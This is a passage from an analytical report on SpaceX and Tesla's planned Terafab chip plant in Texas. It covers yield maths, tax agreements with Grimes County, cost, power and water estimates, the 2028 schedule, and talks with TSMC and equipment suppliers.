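Musk hopes that doing everything from mask-making to testing in one building will create what he called "an incredibly fast recursive loop". To his knowledge, no such building exists. Samsung does all of these things as a company, though, so the new part would be doing them in a single building.

To revise a chip, engineers find a fault, work out its cause, change the design and check the change by simulation. A mask shop then writes new masks with an electron beam, inspects them and repairs them. The fab can start new wafers only after that. The finished wafers go to another plant for packaging, and the packaged chips go back to the designers.

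A shared building removes the shipping, and Terafab would no longer have to wait for a slot on another company's line. The causes of problems are also easier to find, because the people who designed a chip can talk to those who etched it and see all their data, much of which a foundry keeps secret from its customers. With its own line, Tesla might have avoided some of the AI6's delay at Samsung, if that delay came from a queue and not from an unfinished process.

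Having the designers in the same building as the fab does not shorten the processing itself. If a chip has 80 patterned layers and each takes a day, the wafer spends 80 days in the fab. At half a day per layer, it still spends 40 days there, or nearly six weeks.

Wafers do spend much of their time in the fab waiting for machines, and here a pilot line can be much faster than a production fab. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a wafer spends at a machine, including the wait, is

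T = s / (1 − u)

where *s* is the processing time and *u* is the share of the time that the machine is busy. A one-hour step takes two hours if the machine is busy half the time and ten hours if it is busy 90% of the time. A pilot line can afford idle machines. A production fab, which has to earn back their cost, cannot. So most of the speed within the fab would come from spare capacity, and established chipmakers get some of the same benefit when they let urgent wafers jump the queue.

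At least small revisions therefore seem possible within weeks. Fixing a wiring fault may require only a few new masks, which engineers can use on wafers they held back before the wiring steps. Changing the transistors, however, means starting again with a blank wafer. Design work also takes time. Tan told analysts that a typical new chip takes 12 to 18 months, and much of that goes on design and verification, which engineers do on computers.

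The fast loop also works only for chips that use the pilot line's own process. Tesla could not use it to debug a chip that Samsung makes, because the two processes follow different design rules. Once a chip works in Austin, Terafab still has to make it on other machines in Grimes County.

### Why buying the machines is not enough

A chip-making machine can etch or deposit material when it arrives, but its buyer has to find the settings for a particular chip, which engineers call a recipe. The recipe for one etching step covers the gases, their flow and pressure, the temperature, the electrical power and the time. The right settings depend on the film that an earlier machine laid down, and changing them can cause problems fifty steps later. Engineers therefore cannot perfect the steps one at a time and then join them up.

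Chipmaking also involves so many steps that each must be almost perfect. If a process has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the product survives. Raising the success rate to 99.99% per step increases that to 90%.

Contamination is another difficulty. A particle far too small to see can break a wire or join two that should be separate, and traces of metal can spoil transistors without leaving anything visible. Particles come from people, chemicals, pipes and the machines, so every new building has its own contamination problems.

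Finding the source of a defect is slow. The final electrical test may show that a chip has failed but not which step ruined it, perhaps two months earlier. Engineers compare the histories of good and bad wafers. If most of the bad ones went through the same machine, they inspect it, cut open some failed chips, change one setting and run more wafers. They can complete this cycle about four times a year on a line that takes twelve weeks to process a wafer, and about ten times on one that takes five. Inspections along the way catch many defects sooner. Musk's emphasis on speed seems right here, since a faster line gives a newcomer more chances to learn each year.

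A licence should save Terafab years of this work, because Intel will already have found recipes that work together, but a licence cannot transfer everything. Intel has long used a method called Copy Exactly, in which a new fab reproduces the old one's machines and settings in great detail, because small differences can lower yield for reasons nobody understands at first. Terafab would get the most from its licence by doing the same. But Musk and Tan both talk about changing how fabs work, and every change gives up some of what Intel has learned. They could copy first and experiment later, though Musk's plans for the pilot line do not suggest that order.

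Intel's experience with 18A shows how expensive learning a new process can be, even for a company that has made chips for more than fifty years. In April Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said yields would reach the end-of-year target by about the middle of the year, but he expected 18A to take several more quarters to earn normal foundry margins. By July the company had roughly halved the cost of its main 18A laptop chip since January, through better yields, faster processing and larger scale. Intel's manufacturing division, which bears most of the cost of starting up 18A, still lost $2.4 billion in the first quarter and $2.1 billion in the second.

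### How defects become yield

The simplest formula for yield is

Y = e^(−D×A)

where *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the chip in square centimetres. To derive it, divide the chip into a large number *n* of tiny squares, each with a chance of *DA/n* of containing a defect. The chip works only if every square is clean, and the probability of that is (1 − *DA/n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−DA) as *n* grows.

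Because area is in the exponent, large chips suffer far more than small ones:

| Defects per cm² | Yield, 1 cm² chip | Yield, 4 cm² chip | Yield, 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 14% | 2% |

A large AI processor has an area of about 8 cm². Terafab's logic wafers could hold 19.5 million chips of that size each month. About 8.8 million of them would work at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, but only about 360,000 would work at 0.5. To make 8.8 million working chips at the higher defect rate, Terafab would need about 7.4 million logic wafers a month.

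Yield also affects Terafab's output in gigawatts. The figure of about 145 gigawatts a year, based on the former ASML engineer's values, is for a yield of 70%, which for an 8 cm² chip requires about 0.045 defects per square centimetre. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, output falls to about 93 gigawatts, which is still more than the memory wafers could support. At 0.5, it falls below 4 gigawatts, and there would be too few processors to use most of the memory.

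Real yields are usually somewhat better than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, so several often land on a chip that one would have ruined anyway. Designers also add spare circuits and sell chips with a faulty part switched off. These methods help a lot at a yield of 45% and much less at 2%.

Intel can't be placed in the table. Tan has said that defect density on 14A is better than it was on 18A at the same stage, but he gave no numbers, and Zinsner calls 18A yields a closely guarded secret. In any case, Terafab would start with its own defect density, probably much higher than Intel's. It would do well to begin with small chips, because at 0.5 defects per square centimetre the yield of a 1 cm² robot chip is already usable, while that of a large data-centre processor is far too low.

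### Huang's warning and the outsider's reply

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has warned that advanced chip manufacturing is "extremely hard". Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk pushing forward with Terafab at 'light speed'* quotes him as saying that the difficulty lies in "the engineering, the science, and the artistry" of what TSMC does, as well as in building the plant. Huang has an interest in the matter, since Nvidia depends on TSMC and would lose sales if Musk made his own processors. But he is describing the same slow, expensive learning that Intel has been going through on 18A.

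The usual reply is that people raised similar doubts about cars and rockets. Fortune (2026) noted that Musk has no background in semiconductor production, but neither Tesla nor SpaceX began with experience in its industry. Teslarati reported in October 2025 that Musk made a similar argument when asked about markets outside Tesla's core competencies, answering that Tesla had "zero core competency" when it started.

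The precedents do show that Musk can recruit good engineers and keep paying for a project through years of failure. SpaceX's first three launches failed before the fourth reached orbit. His companies have also built on other firms' technology. Tesla based its first car on a Lotus chassis, much as Terafab plans to start from Intel's process.

The analogy with SpaceX and Tesla is weaker on competition. When they started, rocket makers threw their boosters away after each flight, and most carmakers did not take electric cars seriously. Chipmakers have left newcomers no such obvious opening. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have competed on each new process for decades, and others have dropped out, including GlobalFoundries, which gave up on its 7 nm process in 2018. Intel was years late with its 10 nm process. Terafab must also buy most of its machines from the same suppliers as its rivals, whereas SpaceX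 could design its own engines.

Chip failures are also harder to learn from than rocket failures. When a rocket fails, engineers usually know within seconds and have detailed measurements from the flight, while a chip may fail because of something that happened two months earlier. Workers can repair a badly assembled car, but they can't remove a particle from a finished chip. Musk expects production to start slowly even with products that workers can repair. In April he said that output of the Optimus robot would move as fast as the "least lucky, slowest, dumbest part" among its 10,000, and a chip process similarly depends on its worst step.

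Terafab's owners are also its customers, an advantage most new chipmakers lack. Tesla can accept expensive chips from a poor early process if it would otherwise have too few, whereas an independent foundry would lose those orders to TSMC. This could sustain a small fab while its engineers improve the process, but it would not make a million wafers a month affordable at a yield of 2%.

Tesla's battery cells are probably a better precedent for Terafab than its cars or SpaceX's rockets. Like chips, battery cells depend on a manufacturing process in which a small flaw can spoil the product, and Tesla entered the field as an outsider with a plan to change how the industry worked. Tesla now makes cells and uses them in its cars, but Electrek estimates the volume at only about 2% of what Musk first promised.

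## The Texas site and the cost of a million wafers a month

SpaceX wants to build the main plant beside Gibbons Creek Reservoir in rural Grimes County, which has about 29,000 people and lies some 20 miles east of Bryan and College Station. The reservoir cooled a coal-fired power station until the station closed in 2018, according to Electrek (2026). The plan became public on 6 May 2026, when the county gave notice of a hearing on a tax break. Reuters' *SpaceX files plan for $55 billion Terafab chip facility in Texas* (2026) puts the proposed investment at $55 billion and reports that analysts thought the capacity Musk had outlined would need far more.

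### From the county vote to the first permits

On 3 June the county commissioners voted 4 to 1 to create a special tax zone around the reservoir and exempt SpaceX from ordinary county property tax. In return, SpaceX pays $10 million upfront and $20 million a year for 35 years, according to KWHI's *GRIMES CO. COMMISSIONERS APPROVE FULL TAX ABATEMENT FOR SPACEX FACILITY* (2026). David Tullos, who cast the dissenting vote, complained that the process was rushed and felt "more like a capitulation" than a negotiation (KEDT's *Grimes County leaders approve tax break for planned SpaceX chip facility* (2026)).

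A second tax break comes through a Texas state programme called JETI, which lets a company that builds a big plant pay school operating taxes on only half the plant's value for ten years. SpaceX filed eight applications because the project has four phases and the site lies in two school districts, Anderson-Shiro and Iola. Both school boards approved all eight on 14 July. Strategic Partnerships, a firm that follows public contracts in Texas, puts the total benefit at $1.66 billion. Graves (2026) reported in *SpaceX Terafab representatives answer questions at Grimes County Commissioners Court* that the agreements were active by early August.

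Governor Greg Abbott announced the project on 6 August. According to *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026), the first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, and the state has offered SpaceX a $30 million grant. The finished plant would have 100 million square feet of floor space.

That floor area gives a rough check on the November target. TSMC planned about 10 million square feet for its Fab 18 in Tainan, to make a little over a million wafers a year, or roughly 85,000 a month. A building with ten times the floor area might therefore produce about 850,000 wafers a month, so Terafab's announced building is about the right size for a million a month, but its announced budget is much too small.

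Riley Trettel, who runs energy and data-centre development at SpaceX, told a public meeting in Grimes County that work would start "nearly immediately" (TechSpot). Graves (2026) reported on 3 December that SpaceX had filed construction permits and was breaking ground (*SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*). That just meets the 2026 start date in SpaceX's state applications, but almost all of the first phase has yet to be built.

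### What SpaceX has bound itself to do

The binding promises are much smaller than the announced ones. In July, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter capefearadvisors, reviewed the county agreements clause by clause. SpaceX agreed to invest $5 billion by the end of 2030, but $4.5 billion would satisfy the agreements. It must also create 1,800 jobs by the end of 2035, and workers who transfer from Musk's other companies count towards that total. Each of the eight state applications commits SpaceX to only ten jobs, the legal minimum.

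SpaceX can also leave at any time on 30 days' notice. It would then owe the county up to three years of the taxes it had avoided, minus what it had already paid. That penalty is almost nothing while the site is nearly empty, and it grows as the plant does. Joe Fauth, the county judge, called the $20 million a year "guaranteed" in ABC13's *Grimes County grants tax break to SpaceX for proposed facility*, but the guarantee lasts only as long as SpaceX stays.

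The payment is also flat, so the county gains little directly from the later phases. The taxable value of the campus peaks at about $45 billion in 2036, according to capefearadvisors' tally of the schedule in SpaceX's state applications. At the county's present tax rate of about 0.42%, the full tax that year would be around $190 million.

Many residents opposed the deal. One of them, Sadie May, told the June hearing that she was against a tax break "for the world's richest man" (Quartz (2026)). Manufacturing Dive reported that others worried about house prices and the environment, or wanted more say over zoning. SpaceX promised to bring its own fire and ambulance crews and to leave the county's groundwater alone. These promises don't address the traffic and new families that 3,000 jobs will bring to a county of 29,000 people. In December, Graves (2026), in *SpaceX TeraFab project brings growth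 to Navasota and Grimes County*, still reported concern about roads and housing.

### Which sum covers what

Press reports have given at least four prices for Terafab. In March the usual figures were $20 billion (Tom's Hardware) and $25 billion (Electrek). SpaceX had not yet named a site or listed the phases, so those figures are of little use now. In May the county's notice put the cost at $55 billion for "the initial phases" and $119 billion if SpaceX builds every phase. In August the governor put the cost of the first phase at $16.8 billion.

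The state applications suggest that the estimate dropped from $55 billion to $16.8 billion because the first figure covered two phases and the second covers only phase 1. The companies had not explained the drop, as Austria's News.at noted in *Musks Mega-Fabrik* (2026). Manufacturing Dive reports $10.3 billion for phase 1 in the Anderson-Shiro district, which leaves $6.5 billion for Iola. For phase 2, SpaceX estimated $23.8 billion in Anderson-Shiro and another $14.8 billion in its Iola application, which the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026) reproduces.

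| Phase | Anderson-Shiro | Iola | Total | Running total | Year of highest taxable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.3bn | $6.5bn | $16.8bn | $16.8bn | 2029 |
| 2 | $23.8bn | $14.8bn | $38.6bn | $55.4bn | 2032 |
| 3 | $23.8bn | about $14.8bn | about $38.6bn | about $94bn | 2035 |
| 4 | – | – | about $25bn | $119bn | 2037 |

The Iola figure for phase 3 is inferred from the tax schedule, which has the same peak for phases 2 and 3. The phase 4 figure is what remains of the $119 billion. But the first two rows add up to almost exactly $55 billion, so the August announcement probably cut nothing. Reports that assign the whole $55 billion to the first phase, as Strategic Partnerships does, are therefore mistaken.

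The applications do not give a wafer capacity for any phase. SpaceX wrote in its *Project Description* that each phase could make chips on its own, and that it would decide after finishing one phase whether to build the next. The $119 billion is therefore an estimate for a campus that SpaceX may never complete. SpaceX also wrote that long-term expansion could go well beyond it.

SpaceX expects to build phase 1 between 2026 and 2028, and the Iola part of phase 2 between 2029 and 2031. Construction of the rest would continue until about 2036. If SpaceX keeps to this schedule, it will have spent about $55 billion on the site by the start of 2032. The capacity this would buy depends on the price of a fab.

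### The price of a million wafers

Bernstein priced the 140 to 360 fabs that it thought a terawatt a year would need at $5 trillion to $13 trillion. One fab of 50,000 wafers a month would therefore cost

$5 trillion ÷ 140 ≈ $13 trillion ÷ 360 ≈ $36 billion.

A million wafers a month would take twenty of these fabs, which would cost about $720 billion, or $720,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity.

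For logic this seems about right. In late 2024 the American government put Samsung's planned investment in central Texas, most of it at Taylor, at $37 billion, and Samsung's capacity goal for Taylor is 50,000 wafers a month. TSMC's spending gives a looser check. According to capefearadvisors, TSMC spent $40.9 billion on plant and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend $56 billion in 2026. In about that time it built capacity for nearly 100,000 wafers a month at 2 nm. If all the money had gone into that capacity, 50,000 wafers a month would have cost $48 billion. The true figure should be lower, because TSMC was also paying for other processes, packaging plants and fabs that will open later.

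Memory fabs seem to be much cheaper. SK hynix's chairman has said that the company's four fabs at Yongin will need about 600 trillion won, or roughly $100 billion each. One of them should process about 360,000 wafers a month, so the cost is $14 billion per 50,000 wafers a month, or two fifths of Bernstein's figure. Some difference is natural, because DRAM needs fewer layers of wiring than an advanced processor and fewer passes through an EUV scanner. Bernstein applied the same price to all its fabs, even though nearly nine in ten of the wafers at the upper end of its estimate were for memory. Its total for a terawatt may therefore be too high by half or more.

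Priced separately, Terafab's two kinds of capacity cost:

- Logic: 300,000 wafers a month at $37 billion per 50,000, or about $220 billion.
- Memory: 700,000 wafers a month at $14 billion per 50,000, or about $200 billion.

That comes to $420 billion, which is probably too low for Terafab. SK hynix builds in Korea, where construction is cheaper than in Texas, and it already has engineers and suppliers nearby. If memory fabs cost 50% more in Texas, the total rises to about $520 billion. Neither total allows for a newcomer's mistakes, and Terafab also needs packaging lines, a mask shop and its own power stations. A range of $400 billion to $700 billion seems reasonable, but the lower end requires Terafab to build about as cheaply as firms that have done it for decades.

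Strategic Partnerships puts the cost of Micron's campus in New York and Intel's in Ohio at $100 billion each, and TSMC's in Arizona at $265 billion. At $119 billion, Terafab would be among the largest of these projects, but reaching a million wafers a month would cost between one and a half and nearly three times as much as the whole Arizona project.

The same prices give a rough estimate of what SpaceX's phases could produce. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* predicts that the first phase will use Intel's 14A process, so it should be mostly logic. At Bernstein's price, the first phase's $16.8 billion would pay for capacity of about 23,000 logic wafers a month, close to what Rapidus plans for its first year. The first two phases together could produce about 77,000 a month, which is less than Musk wants from the first of his ten fabs.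 All four could produce about 165,000, or perhaps 280,000 if Terafab built the planned mix of logic and memory at the lower prices.

The plan SpaceX filed with Texas would supply between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the November target, and not until about 2036. To reach a million wafers a month for $119 billion, Terafab would have to spend only about $6 billion for each 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity, less than half what SK hynix expects to pay for the same capacity in memory alone.

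### Baron's trillion dollars

In November, Ron Baron, a fund manager who has long held shares in both Tesla and SpaceX, suggested that Terafab would cost a much larger sum, $1 trillion. Musk appeared by video link at Baron's annual investment conference in New York, which Rogers (2026) covered on 6 November in *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference*. According to 金融界, Musk did not dispute the figure and said that total investment might reach it as the project advanced, with the money invested in stages.

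A trillion dollars is somewhat more than the fabs alone should cost. The difference could cover power stations, packaging, overruns and replacements for worn-out machines. The figure may also just be a round number, since Baron is an investor and not a builder of fabs. Musk's answer is more useful as evidence, because it shows that he accepts a cost about eight times the $119 billion in the state applications and suggests that he still has the full target in mind.

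Phillips (2026) points out in *Elon Musk Just Put a $1 Trillion Chip Bill on Tesla's Table* that nobody has said who will pay. SpaceX is the only parent company named in the state applications. Tesla is paying for the pilot line in Austin but has not publicly agreed to pay for anything in Grimes County.

### What SpaceX and Tesla can afford

SpaceX has more cash than almost any company that has started a chip business. It raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June, Hong reported, and sold $25 billion of bonds the same month, mostly to repay a loan. Capefearadvisors estimated that it then had about $105 billion in cash. SpaceX has promised the rating agencies to keep at least $25 billion, so it could spend roughly $80 billion.

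That would cover phase 1 nearly five times over. Spread evenly over three years, phase 1 costs about $5.6 billion a year and phase 2 about $13 billion. SpaceX's AI business alone was already spending $7.7 billion a quarter on equipment and buildings in early 2026. A company spending at this rate can easily afford the first two phases, provided investors keep financing it.

SpaceX does need them to, because its existing businesses use more cash than they bring in. In August it reported a quarterly loss of $541 million on revenue of $7.8 billion. The cash shortfall is larger than the loss, because SpaceX pays for data centres upfront but records the cost gradually. Capefearadvisors estimates the shortfall at about $36 billion a year, based on the first quarter. At that rate, $80 billion would last a little over two years, even without any spending on Terafab.

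Tesla could contribute some money, but not enough. It ended 2025 with about $44 billion in cash and investments, and in January it told investors to expect more than $20 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it for cars, robots and AI.

If Terafab reached its full target of a million wafers a month in 2036, when SpaceX expects to finish the fourth phase, and this cost $720 billion over ten years, it would have to spend an average of $72 billion a year. That is more than TSMC planned to spend on its whole business in 2026. TSMC can pay for its fabs out of profits from selling chips to the rest of the industry, but SpaceX would have to borrow, sell shares or find the money in businesses that do not yet earn that much.

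Selling shares is perhaps the most realistic of these. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion when it listed, and $720 billion is 41% of that. A company can sell that much stock over a decade if investors stay enthusiastic. But they would be paying for a plant whose chips would go mainly to orbital data centres and robots that barely exist, and a fall in the share price would make each new fab more expensive to finance. Borrowing is more limited. Moody's wants SpaceX to reduce its debt relative to its earnings by the end of 2028, just when spending on the site should start to climb.

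### What building in stages would solve

Musk's reply to Baron is sensible as far as it goes. A company that builds in stages does not need a trillion dollars at the start. It can stop after a bad first phase and lose $16.8 billion instead of several hundred billion. It can also wait for a process to work before copying it into more buildings, which matters a great deal for a new chipmaker.

Early phases may also help pay for later ones, though slowly. TSMC reportedly charges about $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer. If phase 1 made 23,000 comparable wafers a month and matched TSMC's yields from the first day, it would save Musk's companies about $8 billion a year in purchases, before wages, materials, power and repairs. If half of that were left after those expenses, it would take nearly ten years to pay for phase 2.

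Building in stages does not reduce the total cost, and the longer SpaceX waits for each phase to succeed, the later it will reach a million wafers a month. To get there soon after 2032, it must commit to the later fabs before it knows whether the first one works, which removes most of the protection that staging provides.

Equipment also ages while the company waits. The tax schedule in the Texas Comptroller's letter on phase 1 lists the Anderson-Shiro part of the plant at $6.6 billion in 2029 and $2.4 billion in 2034. A machine can work long after its taxable value has fallen, but a chipmaker that wants to stay near the leading edge must keep replacing tools. Machines usually account for at least two thirds of the cost of a fab. If they last ten years on average, a $720 billion plant would need around $50 billion a year to replace them.

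### Power

The Real Deal (2026), a property news outlet, reported in March that Musk requires at least 10 gigawatts of power for the full Terafab. The highest demand recorded on the main Texas grid is about 85 gigawatts, so one factory would need nearly an eighth as much. The old coal station at Gibbons Creek produced less than half a gigawatt.

Ten gigawatts is more than the wafers alone seem to need. Each year TSMC uses about 25 terawatt-hours of electricity and can process about 17 million wafers, or roughly 1,500 kilowatt-hours per wafer. At that rate, a million wafers a month would take about 2 gigawatts. Leading-edge wafers need more than TSMC's average, perhaps two or three times as much, because they go through more steps and EUV scanners use a lot of power. That still leaves several gigawatts for other uses. The county agreement mentions AI facilities on the site, and the plans include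 a centre for testing computers for use in space.

SpaceX intends to generate the power itself. Trettel told residents that the company would build gas-fired power stations and "very large battery arrays", and the campus should run largely independently of the Texas grid, according to Techstrong.it. This would spare SpaceX a long wait for a grid connection. It also suits a chip plant, where a brief dip in voltage can ruin wafers in many machines at once. Neil Osnato, a consultant quoted by Facilities Dive, says gas turbines supply steady power and batteries react quickly when demand jumps.

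New gas plants in the United States now cost about $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt, so 10 gigawatts would cost $20 billion to $25 billion, more than the whole budget for phase 1. Turbine makers also have long backlogs. SpaceX probably needs only a few hundred megawatts at first, which is much easier to arrange. But if it wants the full 10 gigawatts in the early 2030s, it will have to order most of the turbines well before it knows how many fabs it will build.

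### Water

A fab rinses each wafer many times in extremely pure water. SpaceX says it will take its industrial water from the reservoir, treat its wastewater on site and reuse what it can, according to KWHI's *SPACEX, GOV. ABBOTT CONFIRM TERAFAB PROJECT IN GRIMES CO*.

The reservoir's water rights allow the holder to consume up to 3.2 billion gallons a year, meaning water that never returns to the reservoir, mostly because it evaporates, as capefearadvisors found in state records. An advanced fab takes in roughly 1,500 to 2,000 gallons of fresh water per wafer. A first phase of 23,000 wafers a month would therefore draw about 400 to 550 million gallons a year, well within the limit even if it returned none.

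A million wafers a month would draw 18 to 24 billion gallons. To stay within 3.2 billion, Terafab would have to recycle or return more than four fifths of its water, and even more if the gas plants also used the reservoir for cooling. The best new fabs aim for recycling rates around 90%, so this is hard but not impossible. A drought would make it harder, because a low reservoir might not supply all the water Terafab has the right to take.

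## The 2028 start date and the supply of machines

Musk gave a target start date for the main plant on a SpaceX conference call on 20 October 2026, about six weeks before SpaceX broke ground in Grimes County. Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) reports that he is aiming for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, while Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* gives the third or fourth quarter. Musk called the schedule "very aggressive" and said "we don't know if we will actually achieve this or not".

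Any error in that date is likely to be a delay, since new fabs often open years late and almost never early. Musk also didn't say how many wafers a month count as volume production. At Bernstein's price, the first phase's budget would pay for capacity of about 23,000 a month, but he could reasonably declare success at a few thousand.

On the same call, Musk said that ASML and other makers of critical machines had expedited their shipments to Terafab. Tom's Hardware reported this in the future tense in its headline and in the past tense in its article. In October, Gibbons Creek had no building to ship machines to, so Musk probably meant that the suppliers had promised earlier delivery dates.

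### A start date that moved forward

In April, TrendForce, relaying Bloomberg, reported that Musk wanted to start making chips around 2029 and increase output after that. Wccftech's *Elon Musk Tells TSMC’s CEO That Terafab Wouldn’t Exist* described the 2029 start as a trial run of 3,000 wafers a month, the size of the pilot line in Austin. Six months later, Musk expected volume production sooner, by the end of 2028, and at the much larger plant.

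Fab schedules rarely get shorter before construction starts. The licence for Intel's 14A process may explain some of the change, because Terafab no longer has to develop its own logic process.

Under the new date, the main plant would also start production at about the same time as the pilot line that is supposed to prepare its process. Musk expects the pilot line to reach real production only in late 2028. Terafab could still learn a good deal from test wafers in Austin during 2027 and early 2028, but it would have to order and install most of the main plant's machines before it knew whether the same machines worked in Austin.

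### How long other fabs took

Volume production in the second half of 2028 would come 19 to 24 months after the groundbreaking. Recent American fabs have taken about twice as long or more.

| Fab | Groundbreaking | Volume production | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, first fab (memory) | May 2015 | July 2017 | 26 |
| TSMC, Tainan, Fab 18 (5 nm) | January 2018 | second quarter of 2020 | about 27 |
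| TSMC, Arizona, first fab (4 nm) | April 2021 | fourth quarter of 2024 | 42–44 |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab (3 nm) | late 2022 | third quarter of 2027 (plan) | about 57 |
| Samsung, Taylor (2 nm) | first half of 2022 | 2027 (plan) | about 60 |
| Rapidus, Chitose (2 nm) | September 2023 | 2028 at the earliest (plan) | at least 52 |
| Terafab, first phase (14A) | December 2026 | second half of 2028 (plan) | 19–24 |

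Some of the long build times had little to do with construction. Samsung slowed work on its Taylor fab when it had too few customers, and the Tesla contract rescued the project. TSMC has brought its second Arizona fab forward. Chief executive C.C. Wei told investors in October that the building was finished and machines were going in, according to Wallstreetcn. Terafab has no shortage of customers, so it should avoid a delay like Samsung's.

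TSMC's first Arizona fab is a more worrying precedent. It fell about a year behind schedule even though TSMC had a customer, a working process and decades of experience. TSMC blamed the delay mainly on a shortage of workers who could install the machines. Terafab will need workers with the same skills in a rural Texas county, while TSMC, Samsung and Micron are all building in the United States.

The best argument for Musk's date is that his companies build quickly. Tesla's Shanghai factory made its first cars within a year of groundbreaking in 2019, and in 2024 xAI set up a data centre with 100,000 processors in Memphis in about four months. SpaceX might well build the shell of a fab faster than TSMC did in Arizona. But faster construction would not shorten the roughly three months a wafer takes to go through a new production line.

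To produce wafers by the end of September 2028, Terafab must start them by the end of June. If it first runs two rounds of test wafers through the whole process, one after the other, the first round must start around the beginning of the year. If installing and adjusting the machines before that takes half a year, they must arrive in July 2027, about seven months after groundbreaking. If production starts at the very end of 2028 instead, Terafab has about ten months from groundbreaking to finish a clean room. Rapidus took 15 months from groundbreaking to the arrival of its first EUV scanner.

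Rapidus is the closest comparison, since it is also a newcomer that runs another company's process (IBM's) in its own fab. It made its first working 2 nm transistors in July 2025, 22 months after groundbreaking. Terafab plans to reach volume production in about the same time. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported that Rapidus still had a 2027 deadline in July 2026. The company then had about 60 potential customers but no firm order for large volumes. By November the date for full-scale production had slipped to 2028 at the earliest.

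Terafab's first phase will reach volume production in the spring of 2031 if it takes as long as Rapidus expects to take, or in the middle of 2030 if it takes only as long as TSMC's first Arizona fab did.

### What Musk and TSMC said about running the plant

A partner that already runs leading-edge fabs could save Terafab some of this time, and for a few days in October TSMC looked as if it might become one. Reports early that month said TSMC was discussing a role in the project, and there was some speculation that it would own and run the plant. On 3 October Musk confirmed the talks on X, writing, "Just discussions, but something may come of it." TSMC did not comment at first, according to Shilov's *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* (2026). On 5 October, Times of Oman's *TSMC in talks with Musk over potential role in Texas Terafab* (2026) described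 the talks as early-stage.

On 7 October Musk ruled out a takeover, saying his companies would build and operate Terafab. He said TSMC might sublease part of the complex but would have no larger role in running it. *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab* (Zhang, 2026) quotes both statements.

TSMC first publicly acknowledged the talks on its earnings call on 15 October, according to *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026). Wei said that TSMC was discussing with Terafab whether it could use some of the plant's capacity, and that they had reached no conclusion. When an analyst asked whether TSMC would own and operate such a fab, Wei replied that different arrangements were possible, "but the fab has to be run by TSMC".

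Musk's and Wei's apparently conflicting statements are compatible if TSMC rents a building at Gibbons Creek and runs it alone. SpaceX would receive rent and perhaps benefit from having an experienced chipmaker nearby. Terafab's engineers would learn little, because TSMC would have strong reasons to keep them out.

Korean chipmakers see the same problem. 박 (2026), in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*, reports an industry view that Musk wants to be closely involved in machines and processes, and that a chipmaker that allows this may be training a future competitor. Wei did not mention this concern, though it would explain his condition.

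TSMC may also decide that it doesn't need Terafab. Wei said on the same call that the company had sent teams to Texas to look at sites for its own fabs. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) describes TSMC as evaluating both its own production in Texas and cooperation with Terafab. A TSMC fab elsewhere in Texas would compete with Terafab for the same workers and machines.

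Samsung responded similarly in April. When the Terafab team asked it for help, Samsung reportedly suggested giving Tesla more capacity at Taylor instead. Of the three companies that can make leading-edge logic chips, only Intel, which has the fewest outside customers to lose, has agreed to let Musk's engineers run its process. Samsung and TSMC have offered or discussed only fabs that they would run themselves.

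### The approach to suppliers

Tesla's team began contacting the makers of machines in the spring. DIGITIMES's *Musk lines up chip suppliers, accelerates Terafab AI fab plan* reported approaches to American and Japanese firms. The Bloomberg report that TrendForce relayed in April named three:

- Applied Materials, an American company whose machines deposit thin films, implant atoms and polish wafers.
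- Lam Research, also American, which specialises in etching and deposition.
- Tokyo Electron of Japan, which dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with resist and develop the pattern after exposure.

Any advanced fab needs all three, so the names are weak evidence of Terafab's technical plans. TrendForce also cited a report by Taiwan's TechNews that the team had contacted Taiwanese suppliers and firms that build fabs.

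Tsai (2026), in *Elon Musk expands South Korean supplier network for Terafab*, reports that by late October Tesla and SpaceX had widened their search in South Korea to companies in nearly every part of the supply chain, from basic piping parts and process materials to components for testing. The inclusion of piping is a good sign that the planning is serious, because a fab needs miles of very clean pipe for gases, chemicals and water, and the builder has to install much of it before the machines arrive.

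Terafab's purchasing managers discussed deliveries and plans for mass production at their meetings in Japan in early November. To start commissioning machines in Austin in the first half of 2027, Tesla must receive the first of them within months of those meetings. That is very little time when chipmakers everywhere are ordering. A supplier can sometimes deliver that quickly by diverting a machine built for another customer, but it will not want to do this often.

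According to 金融界, which relays Nikkei, the industry first asked in March whether Terafab would happen at all. Suppliers have become more interested since then, as the chip shortage has continued and the talks have progressed. Douglas Lefever, chief executive of Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing machines, did not name Terafab but told investors in October that projects were becoming real and could grow into a meaningful long-term market.

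An unnamed executive at a large Japanese equipment maker was more doubtful, telling Nikkei that Terafab's production goals and schedule were completely different from those of a conventional fab project. Nikkei noted in the same report that a leading-edge fab usually takes more than three years from planning to volume production. TSMC made this point in April, and Nenni (2026) used "There are no Shortcuts in Building Fabs!" in the headline of *TSMC to Elon Musk*.

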